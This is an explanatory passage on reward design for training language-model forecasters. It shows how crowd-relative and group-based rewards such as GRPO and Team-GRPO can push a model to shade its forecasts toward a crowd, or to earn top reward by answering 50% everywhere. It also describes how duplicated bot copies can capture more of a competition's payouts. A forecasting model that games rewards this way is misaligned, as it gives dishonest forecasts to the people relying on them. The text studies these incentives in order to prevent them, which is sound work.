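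Gao and colleagues propose another method, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. It works well when the aim is variety. They trained a model to reproduce the spread of opinions in surveys, with two answers per question. Its squared distance from the human distribution was 0.20 before training, and it fell to 0.08 under Team-GRPO but rose to 0.49 under GRPO. Team-GRPO would work badly with the relative score above, because the group's average relative score is minus the variance of its forecasts, whatever the outcome. A model could therefore get the highest possible reward by answering 50% to every question.

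### Scoring a model against an outside crowd

The model's incentive to shade its forecast lasts if the benchmark crowd includes other forecasters as well as the model. Training changes the model's average forecast but not the other forecasters' average, so the gap between the two remains.

As with several accounts, a forecast that fills k of n equally weighted places has a weight of k/n, and the best report moves k/(n + k) of the gap toward the others' average. Suppose a model's evidence supports 80% and the others in a crowd of a hundred average 40%. If the model fills 20 places, its best report is 73.3%. Leaving out only the entry being scored raises that to just 73.6%, because the other 19 copies are still among the remaining 99 forecasts. To remove the incentive, the organiser has to leave out every copy.

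GRPO doesn't remove this incentive if the developer recalculates the crowd forecast for each sampled answer, because each answer then has a different benchmark. A crowd forecast published in the past is the same benchmark for every answer, so it creates no incentive to shade, even if it includes an old forecast by the same model. The danger is therefore greatest when developers simulate the model's effect on a crowd, or keep training it on its scores from a live competition.

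### Rewards used to train forecasting models

None of the training studies described below subtracts a crowd's score from the reward, so none measures how much a model shades its forecasts towards a crowd that includes it. Bereket and Leskovec's comparison is only about the average reward.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and then added a much larger set of synthetic questions. The reward was the negative of the squared error between forecast and outcome. They compared GRPO with a version that omits the division by the standard deviation, and with ReMax, which they describe as using a learned baseline. Without extra safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts from the model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with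 7.9% for the version without the division. They used market prices only to evaluate the model, including in simulated bets that didn't move the price.

Several later projects also reward accuracy against the outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained models on live questions as they resolved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence. Ye and colleagues also trained a model to do this, and had it forecast each event on several dates. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scores as rewards.

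In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) instead rewarded models for matching the Polymarket price, which their forecasts didn't affect. A model does best under this reward by reporting the price it expects, even if the evidence supports a different forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias, because prices are less noisy than outcomes but can be wrong.

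| Study | Reward | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Squared error | Average of 4 answers, or learned | Error of 0.190 for the best model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket |
| Levy | Closeness to market price | Average of 16 answers, then division | Smallest model's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42, against −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| *FutureWorld* | Squared error | GRPO | Forecasts improved over eight days of training |
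| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Five proper scores | Average of 8 answers | Squared error fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with the squared-error reward |
| Afifi and colleagues | Squared error | GRPO | Error of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | Squared error | Group average | Error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 |

The table's rows use different questions and scales, so their results can't be compared. A group-average baseline includes the reward of the answer being scored, but none of the other benchmarks includes the model's output.

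Ye and colleagues measure how far their model beats the crowd, but only in evaluation. They use data from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which defines this margin as the model's logarithmic score minus the market's and hides market prices from the model. Using this margin as a reward would be safe because the model's forecasts aren't part of the market price.

### Noise, finite training and rounding

A training program gets no better evidence about the gain from shading than a careful person would. Sampling more answers to a question doesn't help much, because they are all scored against the same outcome. In the earlier example, it took about 1,600 questions to distinguish the gain from luck in a crowd of ten, and 160,000 in a crowd of a hundred. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues used about 100,000 questions, and the other studies whose question counts are given in the table's sources used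 about 500 to 7,000. That might be enough to learn a shift of 3.6 points in a crowd of ten, but a shift of 0.4 points in a crowd of a hundred would probably be too small to detect.

The exception is again a logarithmic score with a linear pool when everyone else is nearly certain. A model often given questions like this could well learn to shade its forecasts, since about 32 such questions were enough in the earlier example.

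Levy tested how much noisy outcomes slow learning, using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model based on the correct answer. For another, Levy replaced the correct answer with a random 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right. The second got about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that dividing by the standard deviation weakened the thesis's results from training on outcomes.

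Training also stops before models reach the best possible report. The five rewards that Turtel and colleagues compared in 2026 all make honesty optimal, yet calibration errors ranged from 4.3 points with the logarithmic score to 9.5 points with a score that emphasises probabilities near 50%. These differences are much larger than 0.4 points, although they come mostly from single training runs. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that enough repeated training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so training for longer isn't always a solution.

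Bereket and Leskovec's models could report only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, but rounding does not always prevent small shifts from changing a report. If the evidence supports 80%, rounding removes a shift of 0.4 points. But if the evidence supports 79.7%, the same shift lowers the best report to 79.3%, which rounds to 79% instead of 80%. When beliefs are spread evenly between whole percentages, a shift of 0.4 points changes 40% of reports by a whole point, so the average shift is still 0.4 points.

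### Competitions between AI forecasters

Metaculus excludes bots from all its aggregate forecasts by default and labels the aggregates that include them. A bot scored against a default aggregate therefore can't affect its benchmark directly, even if many copies of it take part. It can still affect it indirectly if people copy its forecasts or submit them under their own names.

A proposal for scoring a network of competing forecasters, called "miners", uses a peer score like the one on Metaculus. This score leaves a miner's own forecast out of the benchmark. One version of the formula divides by the total number of miners, including the one being scored, but this only rescales the score. The proposal is unsigned and undated, and it is unclear whether any network adopted it.

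The proposal has no rule for duplicated models. Copies don't create an incentive to shade forecasts here, because comparing them with one another only shrinks their scores. But the network would pay miners in proportion to the square of their total score over recent questions, and pay nothing for a negative total. If a good model competes against 99 other miners, ten copies would each have a total about 8% lower than a single entry's, but together they would earn about 8.4 times as much before the network divides the rewards among all miners.
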